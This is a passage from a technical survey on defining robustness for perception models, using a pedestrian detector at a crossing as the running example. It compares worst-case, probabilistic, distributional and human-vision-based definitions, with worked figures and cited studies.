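The Lipschitz condition limits how much the scores can change in proportion to the change in the image. With L = 2, a change of 0.05 in the image may move the scores by at most 0.1, and halving the change halves that limit. Standard robustness has only the overall limit δ, so even a tiny change in the image may move the scores by the full δ.

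Lipschitz robustness therefore implies standard robustness. Every image in the ball is within ε of the original, so the scores can't change by more than L × ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, standard robustness holds with δ = 0.2. Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness, because it permits those sudden jumps.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is above 0.5, because no other class can score higher than a true class with more than half of the total. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, since the true class could score 0.41 and a wrong class 0.5.

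The standard and Lipschitz properties do not imply the two classification properties, nor do the classification properties imply them. Casadio and colleagues explain this with handwritten digits. If a network is 85% sure that an image shows a 7, a fall to 83% is harmless under both kinds of definition, and a fall to 45% that changes the answer to 9 is bad under both. But suppose the network starts at 51%. A fall to 49% changes the class although the scores have hardly moved, so it breaks classification robustness but can satisfy standard robustness. A rise to 91% keeps the class but is a large, unjustified jump in confidence, so it satisfies classification robustness but can break standard robustness.

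They conclude that engineers should avoid both classification properties where possible. The answer should change near a real boundary between classes, and a requirement that forbids this can contradict itself. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of each and would need both labels. The crossing study has such boundaries because its detector must find pedestrians within a metre of the crossing, and two successive video frames may show someone just outside that limit and then just inside it.

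But a car has to decide whether to brake. If it brakes at a confidence of 50% or more, a fall from 51% to 49% changes its decision, and standard robustness does not rule that out. Casadio and colleagues also concede that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret and Lipschitz robustness the hardest. Few people could say what it means in practice for the scores to move at most twice as far as the pixels.

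They tested the properties on small networks that classify pictures of clothing and German traffic signs, with a program that checked 200 test images from each set. The results show how demanding a proof for every point in a ball can be:

| Share of images that satisfy | Clothing, ordinary training | Clothing, Lipschitz training | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
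| Classification robustness | 1.5% | 34% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Standard robustness | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training for the stronger property helped with the weaker one. But the limits were not equally strict. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition let the scores move by at most 1, while the standard condition let them move by up to 10. Some of the difference between 100% and 0% in the bottom row may therefore come from these settings and not from the definitions.

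### Averages over many kinds of change

Local robustness concerns one image and everything near it, and fog is not near it. A foggy photograph differs from a clear one at almost every pixel. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start instead from a family C of image corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. They define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over that family:

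average over c in C of: P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here c(x) is the corrupted image, y is the true label, and P is the probability over images drawn from the usual source. The average is meant to weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world.

The weights given to different conditions can decide the result. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of images with noise or blur and on 30% of images with fog. If noise, blur and fog count equally, it scores 76%. If fog makes up only 2% of the cases, it scores 97.6%, even though it is still right on only 30% of the images with fog.

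Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this with a common formula for adversarial robustness, which takes the worst case over small changes δ:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of: P(f(x + δ) = y)

Read literally, this formula adds the same δ to every image. In most attacks, the attacker tailors δ to each image, which is harder to withstand. The order of "minimum" and "probability" determines which of these cases the formula describes.

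They also define a stability version of the average, P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)), where ε(x) is now a slightly altered image. It measures how often the model keeps its answer, right or wrong. Both averages depart from Freiesleben and Grote's rule that one failure in the domain is enough to break robustness. They fit the general form only if the average itself is the target, and the average can then hide a disastrous result for one corruption.

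### The worst mix of conditions

A car doesn't meet one condition at a time in a fixed proportion. It may have clear weather for 95% of its journeys in one region and 70% in another. Distributional robustness treats the whole mix as the thing that changes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, give a definition that they apply to wireless systems but state for any system or algorithm. It has two conditions:

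h(P) ≤ t for every P in 𝓜

|h(P) − h(P₀)| ≤ l × ε for every P within distance ε of P₀

P is a probability distribution over conditions, P₀ is the true distribution, and 𝓜 is the set of distributions under consideration. The function h(P) is a measure where lower is better, such as the share of wrong answers. The first condition requires h(P) to be at most t. The second requires the rate at which h(P) changes as the distribution changes to be at most l.

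Requiring both conditions rules out systems that meet only one. If t is reasonably low, a system that performs equally badly everywhere meets the second condition but not the first. A system can also stay under the ceiling, as the first condition requires, but vary too widely to meet the second.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish one-sided from two-sided robustness. The vertical bars in the second condition make it two-sided, so an improvement counts against the system as much as a deterioration. Without the bars, the condition is one-sided and only deterioration counts. If the ceiling t is high enough not to matter, the one-sided version leads to min-max optimisation, which means choosing the design whose worst cost over all the mixes is lowest. The usual training against adversarial perturbations is also based on min-max optimisation.

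In their terms, a robust system keeps a fixed design, whereas an adaptive one adjusts. In their example, a driver who drives slowly in fog of any density is following a robust strategy, while one who measures the visibility and adjusts the fog lights is following an adaptive one. The ISO/IEC draft discussed earlier would count a system as robust if it detected fog and handed over to a person, but under this distinction that system would be adaptive.

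### The probability that a change causes an error

Worst-case definitions treat one bad change in a million like a million bad changes. Probabilistic robustness asks how common the bad ones are. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for one image x and a radius γ:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn at random from within distance γ of x

If 999,999 out of a million random changes to an image don't alter the model's answer, the probability that the answer stays the same is 0.999999. The model is still not locally robust at that image, because at least one change alters the answer.

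Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, replace f(x) with the true label y, so their formula gives the probability that the answer is correct, but their explanation still describes a prediction that "remains unchanged". *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also mixes the two definitions. It counts a changed image as adversarial if the answer differs from the true label, but describes probabilistic robustness as the chance of an unchanged prediction. The two definitions agree whenever the model classifies the original image correctly. For a scan that the model consistently misreads, robustness is 1 if it means an unchanged prediction and 0 if it means a correct one.

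The definition can also be written in terms of failures, a form that *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes to Webb and colleagues (2018). An attack succeeds on a changed image if the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class is zero or more. For example, if the best wrong class scores 3.5 and the true class scores 4, the difference is −0.5, so the model is still right. The probability of failure is the total probability of all the changes that make the attack succeed, and probabilistic robustness is 1 minus that probability.

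Zhao argues that this is the more practical view when nobody is attacking, since safety engineers usually need a risk below some limit rather than zero risk. The crossing example partly supports him. If each image carried a one-in-a-million risk of error, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce an error about every nine hours, and the next component ignores errors that last for a single image. But this assumes the errors are independent. Fog and low sun last for many images in a row, and the errors they cause may too.

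The result also depends on how the tester draws the random changes. Casadio and colleagues sampled random points near their images and found that standard robustness held for all of them and strong classification robustness for more than 98%. They called these figures deceptively high because random sampling rarely finds the difficult cases in a space with so many dimensions. Zhao would presumably reply that ordinary use may rarely produce those cases either, but this follows only if ordinary use resembles the sampling. Random pixel noise, for instance, is a poor model of fog. Of the 15 studies in Zhao's overview of ways to estimate these probabilities, 12 used pixel noise of this kind.

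Defining robustness for a whole model also requires choosing how to combine the local values for individual images. Zhao describes averaging them over all the images the model may receive, which requires knowing how often each kind of image occurs. The same average can describe very different detectors. A detector with an average of 0.99 might get every changed version of 99% of the images right and every version of the other 1% wrong, and that 1% could all be images of children. Another detector with the same average might have a 1% risk of error on each image.

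One remedy is to set a tolerance for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) allows the model to misclassify a small proportion of the nearby variations of each image. If that proportion is 5%, the detector with an even 1% risk passes on every image, while the one that fails completely on some images does not pass on those. As the allowed proportion approaches zero, the requirement approaches worst-case robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that "probabilistic robustness" is often ambiguous because researchers differ in what they treat as random. Its own measure is the probability of correct predictions in a randomly chosen neighbourhood.

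A model that is correct throughout a ball is also correct with probability 1 under random changes within it, so worst-case robustness is the stronger property. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in practice, using 229 trained models, seven image-classification datasets and 13 training methods. In most cases, training on the worst changes also improved results on random ones, and did so more than methods designed for random changes. Training on random changes didn't similarly improve worst-case results. Training on the worst changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which the methods designed for random changes mostly preserved. These results concern small changes around each image, so a carmaker can't use them to choose a training method for fog.

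### Two detectors in fog

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Three systems report whether someone is on the crossing in the same set of scenes, and in half of the scenes someone is. Testers then add fog to every scene. Detector A is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 76% in fog. Detector B is right 80% of the time in clear weather and 72% in fog. System C always answers "no", so it is right 50% of the time in any weather.

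| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from clear weather to fog, in points | 19 | 8 | 0 | C |
| Accuracy in fog divided by accuracy in clear weather | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
| Average accuracy if 10% of scenes are foggy | 93.1% | 79.2% | 50% | A |
| Lowest accuracy over all mixes of clear weather and fog | 76% | 72% | 50% | A |
| Errors in fog minus the lowest error rate in clear weather, in points | 19 | 23 | 45 | A |

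Measures of change rank C first, then B, then A, while measures of level rank A first. A is more accurate than B in both kinds of weather, so if accuracy is all that matters, A is the better choice for any mix of the two.

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) lists several scores for measuring robustness, including the ratio in the second row. Another, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy in changed conditions with what is typical of models that are equally accurate in normal conditions. Suppose detectors that score 95% in clear weather typically score 80% in fog, and those that score 80% in clear weather typically score 60% in fog. Then A is 4 points below the typical score and B is 12 above, although A is still the better detector in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar difference between measures when they tested real classifiers. Newer classifiers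 made fewer errors on corrupted images, but their relative loss of accuracy had barely changed.

The last row of the table shows how changing the reference can reverse the ranking of A and B. Wang and colleagues first define a "purely robust" decision as one whose cost stays close to its own original cost. B does better by that standard, because its error rate rises by 8 points in fog while A's rises by 19. They then point out that such a decision may be far from the best one available, and compare its cost with the lowest cost that any available option achieves under the true conditions. If the true condition is clear weather, that lowest cost is A's error rate of 5%. A then does better, because its 24% error rate in fog is 19 points above that reference, while B's 28% is 23 points above it.

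The ISO/IEC draft already raised the choice between limiting how far performance may drop and setting a fixed minimum, and a slight rewording can turn one into the other. Freiesleben and Grote limit how far performance may move from its starting point. Ben Braiek and Khomh base their definition on this one, but say that changes must not degrade performance "below the permitted tolerance level", which reads as a fixed minimum.

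A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when many of its answers change. B's accuracy falls by eight points in fog, but some of its wrong answers may become right while more of its right answers become wrong. Depending on how many wrong answers become right, B changes its answer on between 8% and 48% of the scenes, and A on between 19% and 29%. A may therefore be the more stable of the two when stability is measured by unchanged answers, but the accuracy figures alone can't show whether it is.

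The drop can still be worth looking at, because a large one can be a warning about conditions that nobody has tested. If thicker fog lowered each detector's accuracy by the same number of points again, A would be right 57% of the time and B 64%. An engineer who expects such conditions might reasonably prefer B. But the real losses may not follow a straight line, which is a reason to extend the domain and measure both detectors in thicker fog.

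C, the extreme case, is locally robust at every image and every radius, and its Lipschitz constant L is zero. Its probabilistic robustness is 1 if "robust" means an unchanged answer, and 0.5 on average if it means a correct one. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is relative to a model's initial state, and that analysing it is only meaningful once the model generalises sufficiently well under its original conditions. This condition excludes C, but they don't specify how well is sufficient, so it is unclear whether B qualifies at 80%.

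### What the form settles and what it leaves open

The requirement "the detector shall be robust" leaves out parts of the general form. For the crossing, a complete version might read: "In any fog with visibility of at least 100 metres, the share of pedestrians found at 50 metres shall be no more than five points lower than for the same scenes in clear weather." The two test teams from the earlier example could no longer reach opposite verdicts by testing different things, because adding random noise to stored photographs would not test this requirement.

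Two other choices are easy to overlook because they are implicit in the target and how it is measured. One is the reference, which may be the model's earlier answer, the true label, a fixed minimum or the best available alternative. The other is how to combine the results, for instance by requiring success in every condition, in most of them or on average. In the fog example, changing these choices alone changed which detector did best.

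The formula doesn't specify the domain or the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain to the user and say that both always depend on context. They also rule out a domain that includes everything, because any model's performance drops under some conditions. The formula can't be used to decide whether the limit should be 100 metres or 60, or whether a drop of five points is acceptable when the people missed are the ones on the crossing.

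## Why is robustness hard to define formally for perception?

Anyone writing a robustness requirement for a pedestrian detector has to choose a target, a domain of changes and a tolerance. Even before making these choices, they face the difficulty that nobody can write down the detector's correct output for every image.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A sorting program must output the numbers it was given in ascending order. That specification is complete, so it still determines the correct output if a tester changes one of the numbers. A pedestrian detector has no such specification. If a tester darkens a photograph until a man in a black coat almost merges with the road, the tester has to ask someone to look at the new image, or know who was standing there, to find out what the detector should report.

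Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried to define "pedestrian" with a dictionary in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a French industry and research group. Its definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but the dictionary then uses "human" to define "person", and each new word needs its own definition. They acknowledge that every non-mathematical definition has this problem, but it matters more in perception because the gap between the word "human" and a grid of brightness values is so large.

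Car safety standards assume that a specification exists. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed the software methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. They found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply, even if engineers can understand how the model works internally.

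Like the National Academies, Delseny and colleagues would treat the training data as part of the specification and hold it to similar standards, such as completeness and consistency. Salay and Czarnecki consider a training set an inadequate substitute for a rule that covers every case. Their objection is hard to answer for robustness, because the data may contain the right answer for the original photograph but not for the darkened copy, unless someone has labelled that too.

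### Pixel distance does not match meaning

Local robustness avoids the need for the missing definition by assuming that the right answer stays the same for every image within a set distance of a given image. But the distance in pixels can be small when the object has changed and large when it hasn't.

In a black-and-white image of 1280 by 960 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a pedestrian 50 metres away might fill 1,200 of the 1.2 million pixels. If someone edits the image to replace the pedestrian with road, and this changes each of those pixels by 0.3, the distance from the original is 0.3 × √1,200, or about 10.4, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Brightening the whole image by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a distance of 0.01 × √1,228,800, or about 11.1. Any limit on this distance that allows the harmless brightening therefore also allows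 the image without the pedestrian.

The largest change to any single pixel is a better measure for this pair, but it fails for small rotations, which can turn a black pixel white at an edge. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from another group, which had slightly rotated or shifted small photographs of a dog and a horse. In each, at least one colour value changed by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed. The animals are still easy to recognise, but a model classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck.

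Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure. They showed 399 people 25 images each and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a model, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. For the third group, the researchers edited images of digits by hand and used an algorithm to alter photographs. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

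| Size of the change | Images | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Square-root distance of 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Largest change of 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for digits. People were confident about their new answers, so the edits had probably turned one digit into another. With the photographs, average confidence fell to about 3 on a five-point scale, and many people may have been guessing at a spoiled picture rather than seeing a new object. The photographs were also only 32 pixels wide.

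Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter limit on pixel distance might exclude every change that fools people. This is a fair defence of the measure, but a limit that tight also excludes rotation, fog and most other changes that affect a car camera's images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that models trained to withstand small changes to each pixel still fail on small rotations and shifts.

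Other ways of measuring distance have similar problems. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the largest-change measure a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", justified because digital sensors round off tiny differences. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that three other pixel distances can put two different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Sharif and colleagues tried structural similarity, a score with a maximum of 1 that usually agrees better with human judgement. The horse and its slightly altered copy scored 0.36. A portrait of an actress scored 0.87 against a noisy version of itself, but 0.95 against a version with her face replaced by an actor's.

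### Models that ignore real changes

Training for local robustness is meant to make a model less sensitive, so that its answer changes less often when the object hasn't changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this training can make the model too insensitive, so that it more often gives the same answer when the object has changed.

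The experiment used handwritten digits, the only vision task for which anyone had trained models to withstand large pixel changes. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

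Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of ordinary test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could move it away from the original label. On the automatic images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it relied on the corrupted-instance definition, and these changes had altered the true label.

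On the automatically generated images that people saw as a new digit at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary model agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a model designed to resist pixel changes. Agreement with people fell as the researchers trained models against larger changes.

This is partly because the digits in the training data are tidy and centred, so a model can classify them using crude cues that survive large pixel changes, such as the number of bright pixels. Adding shifted and rotated copies to the training data improved agreement with people, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

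Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs, especially those with small objects, because a small pixel change is enough to hide the object. They had no photographic models robust enough to test this. Their experiment shows that a badly chosen radius can cause the problem, but not that pedestrian detectors already have it.

A distance that matched meaning would remove the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues define such a distance as one that puts every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, and they prove that building it is as hard as solving the original task. A developer who had it could keep one labelled example of each class and give each new image the label of the nearest example. This would classify every image perfectly and make the detector unnecessary.

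A robustness requirement needs less than this, since it only has to set a safe radius around each image. But setting that radius still requires knowing how far each image can change before it stops showing a pedestrian. Sharif and colleagues consider a separate limit for each image, but point out that people may have to judge every image unless someone finds an automatic method.

### When the right answer is uncertain

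Suppose a tester takes two photographs that differ only in whether someone is on the crossing, and adds the same simulated fog to both. As the fog thickens, the contrast between the pedestrian and the road falls below the smallest brightness step the file can store, and the two images become identical. A detector that receives only the image must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one. A fog requirement therefore has to specify how visible the pedestrian must still be.

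In lighter fog, or when a parked van hides all of a pedestrian but one leg, a careful person may be unsure whether someone is on the crossing. Czarnecki and Salay list several sources of this uncertainty, including vague concepts, distance, occlusion, sensor limits and disagreement between labellers. They suggest borrowing from measurement engineering, where the true value of a quantity is generally unknown and engineers report their uncertainty instead of claiming accuracy. A detector could report a 70% chance that someone is on the crossing, and the requirement would limit the uncertainty allowed in each driving situation.

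A robust detector should therefore change its reported probability when thickening fog hides the evidence, and one that still reports 99% is faulty. A limit on how far the scores may move could penalise the better detector. To specify how far the scores should move, testers would need to know how often someone is on the crossing in images that look like this one. Czarnecki and Salay propose measuring disagreement between labellers but give no figures. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide, because ten labellers can all miss the same hidden child.

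### What should stay stable in boxes and tracks?

A classifier's answer either changes or doesn't, but some changes to an image should change a detector's boxes. If the camera turns slightly to the left, a pedestrian's box should move to the right in the image. Salay and Czarnecki call a rule that a given change in the input must produce a given change in the output an equivariant.

Whether a box has moved too far depends on the measure. Suppose a distant pedestrian's box is 60 pixels tall and 20 wide, and noise shifts the detector's box sideways by 7 pixels. The overlap (shared area divided by total area) falls to 0.48, just below the usual limit of 0.5, so the detection counts as a miss. For a nearby pedestrian with a box of 300 by 100 pixels, the same shift gives an overlap of 0.87 and passes. For the distant pedestrian, 7 pixels is about 20 centimetres on the road, well within the 50-centimetre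 limit in the crossing study. So the detector can fail a robustness test based on overlap and still pass one based on position.

The order of errors matters as well, because a tracker follows each object over successive images to estimate its movement. Two detectors might each miss a pedestrian in 10 images out of 100. The next component in the crossing study ignores isolated misses, but if all 10 come in a row, a car at 60 km/h travels more than five metres without detecting the pedestrian. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) therefore defines errors over sequences of images as well as single images, and sorts the sequences into patterns.

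*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for lane-keeping software. It sets separate limits for missed lane markings, false markings, position errors and the length of a run of errors. A single number for "stability" would not show which of these had got worse.

### Tolerance is a judgement about risk

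Shahbeigi and colleagues show how to derive a tolerance from a safety rule for the whole car. The rule is that the chance of the car leaving the safe part of the road must be below one in 100 million per hour. Using the car's width and speed and the width of the lane, they calculate that the car's estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then have to decide how often the lane detector may be wrong on a single image. They want the chance of failure over a run of 143 images to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors on successive images were independent, a detector could be wrong on 86% of images and still meet this limit, because the chance of being wrong on all 143 would be 0.86¹⁴³, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But they assume that errors become more likely as a run continues, which lowers the allowed error rate to 2.7%. After accounting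 for test results and safeguards elsewhere in the system, they settle on a required accuracy of 88.9%, which allows errors on 11.1% of images. The starting risk is the same in all three cases, so most of the difference comes from assumptions about how errors cluster and what the rest of the car can correct.

A tolerance can also change by accident when a requirement on the car is translated into one on the model. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit the detector's mean squared error to "0.66 m" to match the limit on position. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the position limit.

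Few requirements have even this much reasoning behind them. Singh (2021), in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety*, writes that experts set most requirements for automated cars from experience and tend to use the same conservative values in different driving conditions. Singh gives the example of a detector that needs high recall and high precision on a highway but could manage with high recall alone in a pedestrian zone, presumably because an unnecessary stop does less harm at walking pace. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk", and someone has to decide what is reasonable, because that can't be derived mathematically, before mathematics can be used to work out what the detector must achieve.

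### Specifying part of the answer

Salay and Czarnecki reply that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A partial specification is a formal rule that every input and output must satisfy, even though it doesn't determine the output in every case. They describe several kinds:

- A necessary condition rules things out. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so a taller object is almost certainly not one.
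- A sufficient condition rules things in. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. Someone in a wheelchair fails this condition but can still be a pedestrian.
- An invariant names a change that must not affect the answer, such as moving the image one pixel to the right or adding snow.
- A constraint from context uses the surroundings. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

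These rules apply to any number of images, including unlabelled ones. Developers can use them to check the data, guide training, test the finished model and catch implausible outputs while the car is driving. If the detector is unsure, a simple program can fall back on the height rule and treat every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. This is cautious, but it also treats litter bins as people.

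The rules are hard to apply to pixels because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that software can fit to an image, although the software still has to learn part of that description from examples. Height is easier because a lidar can measure it, but the software must first decide which points belong to one object. For example, a tall parent with a child on their shoulders can exceed 8 feet if the software treats them as one object.

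Invariants have a different weakness, which is that small changes add up. Suppose a detector's answer must never change when an image moves one pixel to the right, leaving a black strip on the left. After 1,280 moves, any image 1,280 pixels wide is completely black, so the detector must give every such image the same answer as the black one. The rule therefore needs an exception for pedestrians who leave the picture, and applying the exception requires knowing where the pedestrian is. Adding a little more snow each time leads to the same result.

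Another option is to specify the behaviour of the whole car. In lecture slides, Seshia asks how anyone could specify "a car" and separates system-level properties from component-level ones. Testers can check that a car stops for a person on a test track without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the detector's supplier can't tell from the rule for the car which errors to avoid.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

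A definition can also refer to the scene that produced the image. Let s be the facts of the scene, such as who is standing where, and let e be the conditions, such as fog density, sun angle and camera angle. If r(s, e) is the resulting image and c(s) is the correct statement about the scene, the requirement is:

for every e in E: f(r(s, e)) = c(s)

Here f is the detector and E is the set of conditions that count. A small rotation of the camera is now a small change in e, however many pixels it affects. Painting out the pedestrian isn't in E, because it misrepresents s. This removes much of the mismatch between distance and meaning.

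Drenkow and colleagues describe a robustness test as an intervention on one cause of the image, such as the weather, that makes its rare values common and leaves the street signs or pedestrians unchanged. But in their model the correct label depends on the image and the task, as it does when people label photographs, so dense fog could change the label even though the pedestrian is still there. To avoid this, testers have to take the label from the scene itself, which they can do in a simulator or on a test track but often not for ordinary recordings.

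The definition also needs r, the process that turns a scene into an image. Outdoors, nobody can set the fog to a chosen density, so testers rely on a simulator, whose fog may not look like real fog. Someone also has to choose E and decide which facts belong to the scene and which to the conditions. An open umbrella, for example, is part of how a pedestrian looks but also an object that hides them.

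### What more data could change

More data would reduce some of these obstacles. Training on half-altered digits labelled by people could teach a model not to ignore real changes. Recordings of real fog, with a second sensor to detect people, could establish how often a faint grey shape is a person. Long test drives could show whether errors occur singly or in runs. That evidence would replace the assumptions that account for the difference between 86% and 2.7% in the lane example.

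If two different scenes produce identical images, more data will not help a system tell them apart, although adding a radar might. Whether a child with one foot on a scooter is a pedestrian, and how much risk is reasonable, also cannot be settled with data. People have to decide these two questions, and engineers can then write the decisions into the requirement.

It is less clear whether the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning can be resolved. With enough human judgements, developers could train a model to measure distance more as people do. But the definition of robustness would then depend on a second learned model, which would make its own errors and also lack a complete specification.

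## Can human vision settle which image changes a system must tolerate?

People can usually tell whether a darkened photograph still shows a pedestrian, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) based a requirement on this ability. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either. Experiments with people then determine which changes the system must tolerate, so the developer doesn't have to choose a perturbation radius or a fog density.

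### From a frost filter to a measured range

Software can add frost or blur to photographs, but the same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening, for example, may reveal a car on a dark street but wash out one on a sunlit street. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change, Δv, instead of the setting. They combine two existing scores of image quality. One estimates whether a person could notice the change. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

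Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF

This method works for noise, blur, lighting and colour, but not for rotation. It also gives only one score for the whole image. A pedestrian 50 metres away fills about a thousandth of the image, so a smear on the lens could hide them completely and barely change the score.

To choose the image changes, Hu and colleagues used a checklist of things that can go wrong between the light source and the camera. Of the 50 changes available in two software collections, 45 matched an item on the checklist and 31 of those could vary smoothly, and the team tested eight.

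About 2,000 people took part online. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each change and collected five answers per image, 80,000 in all. They then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They used the same method to find a second limit, based on how often answers for the altered photographs matched those for the originals.

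| Change | Limit for correct answers (Δv) | Limit for unchanged answers (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

By this measure, people could still recognise cars after blur had removed nearly all the visual information. These ranges are far wider than the small pixel changes in most definitions of local robustness.

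The limits depend partly on the size of the experiment, because they mark the point where a drop in participants' performance becomes statistically detectable. With more participants, a smaller drop would be detectable, so the tolerated range would shrink. A safety engineer would probably prefer to decide first how large a drop matters.

Two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave similar results, so the limits should hold for other photographs from the same source. They don't carry over to other sources. For CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. The distant pedestrian at the crossing is also only a few dozen pixels tall, so a requirement for that detector would need its own experiment.

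### Checking a model

Hu and colleagues define two kinds of requirement. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered within the human limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to keep its answers as often over the whole tolerated range as it does on the 5% of images that changed least. Developers can check this second requirement on unlabelled recordings.

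To test ResNet50, a widely used classifier, against Gaussian noise, they drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added random amounts of noise within the limit. Accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points. ResNet50 failed because, after allowing for sampling error, they could not be 95% confident that there was no drop.

None of the 13 models they tested passed at that level of confidence, but on ordinary photographs the models lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. The ResNet50 test allowed one point for sampling error, so to pass, the model would have had to score a point higher on noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the originals. The losses on CIFAR-10 were more serious, between 0.8 and 8 points.

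Both requirements compare the model with itself, so a poor model can pass them. A poor model can also pass the ISO/IEC draft's limit on the drop in performance. The human experiment determines how far the images may change, but someone still has to set a minimum accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also report faults that existing benchmarks had missed. These benchmarks apply each change at five fixed strengths, which often cover a different range from the one people tolerate. On CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression, the model that the benchmark ranked first of seven came fifth for correctness, as its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.4%. Another model came second on both the benchmark and correctness, but it kept only 93.7% of its answers unchanged, the lowest share of the seven.

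That last figure is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy, which was 99.4% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered images. At those accuracies, the model can have switched between "car" and "not car" on at most 4% of the images. The figures are consistent only if a switch such as "cat" to "dog" also counted as a changed answer. In a third case, the model fell short by a tenth of a percentage point. The mismatch between the ranges is better evidence against the benchmarks than these individual rankings are.

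### Some altered images mislead people too

Adversarial perturbations raise a different problem because they may destroy what the original label described. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that got 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images right under attack, a record at the time. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the classifier had misclassified.

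They judged 727 of these images invalid because too few of the four people gave the original label for it to count as still visible. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, often because the picture now clearly showed something else. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

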